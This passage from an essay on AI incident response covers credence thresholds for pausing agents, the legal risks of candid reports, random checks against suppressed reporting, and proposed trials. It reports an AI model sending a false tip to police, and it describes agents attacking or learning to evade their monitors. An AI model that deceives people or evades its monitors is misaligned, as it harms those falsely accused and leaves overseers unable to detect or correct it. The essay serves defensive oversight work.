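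Words such as "probable" avoid the appearance of precision, but the officers' answers show that they also hide disagreement.

### Speed, blame and gaming

An agent can do a lot of damage before someone finishes filling in a table. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants at the NIST workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond.

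Overseers can do most of the work beforehand. Saul (2026), who manages a customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises preparing a decision tree for each system that covers what staff can isolate and the consequences of doing nothing. Engineers can also turn the thresholds into automatic rules. If there is no time to check, pausing the agent is better than ignoring the alert once credence in E passes 0.2. If the prior is 0.1, any alert with a likelihood ratio above 2.25 raises credence past that threshold. The system can pause the agent on such an alert, and a person can then check and lift the pause.

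Some of the worst delays in 2026 occurred before anyone had a report to assess, so a faster calculation would not have shortened them. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to police in Philadelphia on 18 July, and according to TechRadar, the company took 72 days to detect it.

Managers, regulators and courts need to know whether an incident happened, and "50 percent" can sound evasive to them. Overseers can record a firm answer once a named check has settled the question. Until then, "unconfirmed, agent paused, log check due by noon" is accurate, and someone can be held to it. A credence of 0.5 can justify a pause, but a company should wait for the check before publicly accusing a supplier or dismissing an employee.

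Written credences can also create legal risk. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report could help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when. An overseer who wrote "0.5" and left the agent running might have to justify that decision if the breach proved real. Recording the expected costs and the check they ordered would help show that the decision was reasonable at the time, but it wouldn't remove the risk. This is one reason for the protection GovAI proposes for candid early reports.

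People who know the thresholds may try to exploit them. A team that wants to avoid a pause could describe a breach so vaguely that it seems too unlikely to check, or not report it at all. Overseers can make this harder by asking reporters for observations and setting the numbers themselves. They should also check a random sample of the occasions without a report. In 1,000 occasions, the source in the running example makes no report on 820, and 10 of those are breaches, so 200 random checks would find about 2. If someone were suppressing half of the true reports, the same number of checks would find about 13. The checks would cost 100 units, but they would also give overseers error rates that they otherwise have to guess.

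Agents may also learn what triggers a response. The agencies warn that an agent's output may contain attacks aimed at the monitor, and recommend keeping monitors and logs where the agent can't reach them. They also advise organisations recovering from an incident during training to avoid methods that would make later misbehaviour harder to detect. If an agent has learned to evade a monitor, the monitor's old error rates no longer apply, and the absence of an alert is weaker evidence of good behaviour than before.

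### Whether it works in practice

No published trial appears to have tested a procedure like this on AI incidents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the agencies drew on established guidance for cyberattacks and on NIST's experience testing models. That experience is relevant, but it can't show whether reviewers who write down priors and filing rates make better decisions than those who don't.

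A trial would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could take incident reports that have since been confirmed or disproved, add some forwarded copies and withdrawn reports, and randomly assign reviewers to use either the procedure or their usual methods. They could then add up the losses from each reviewer's decisions, including the time spent. NIST's planned tabletop exercises on AI incidents would be a natural setting.

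In the running example, checking each report first saves 0.5 units compared with pausing every time. If the time needed to fill in the record outweighs that saving, a team that would otherwise pause after every report should keep pausing and use the full procedure only for incidents where more is at stake.
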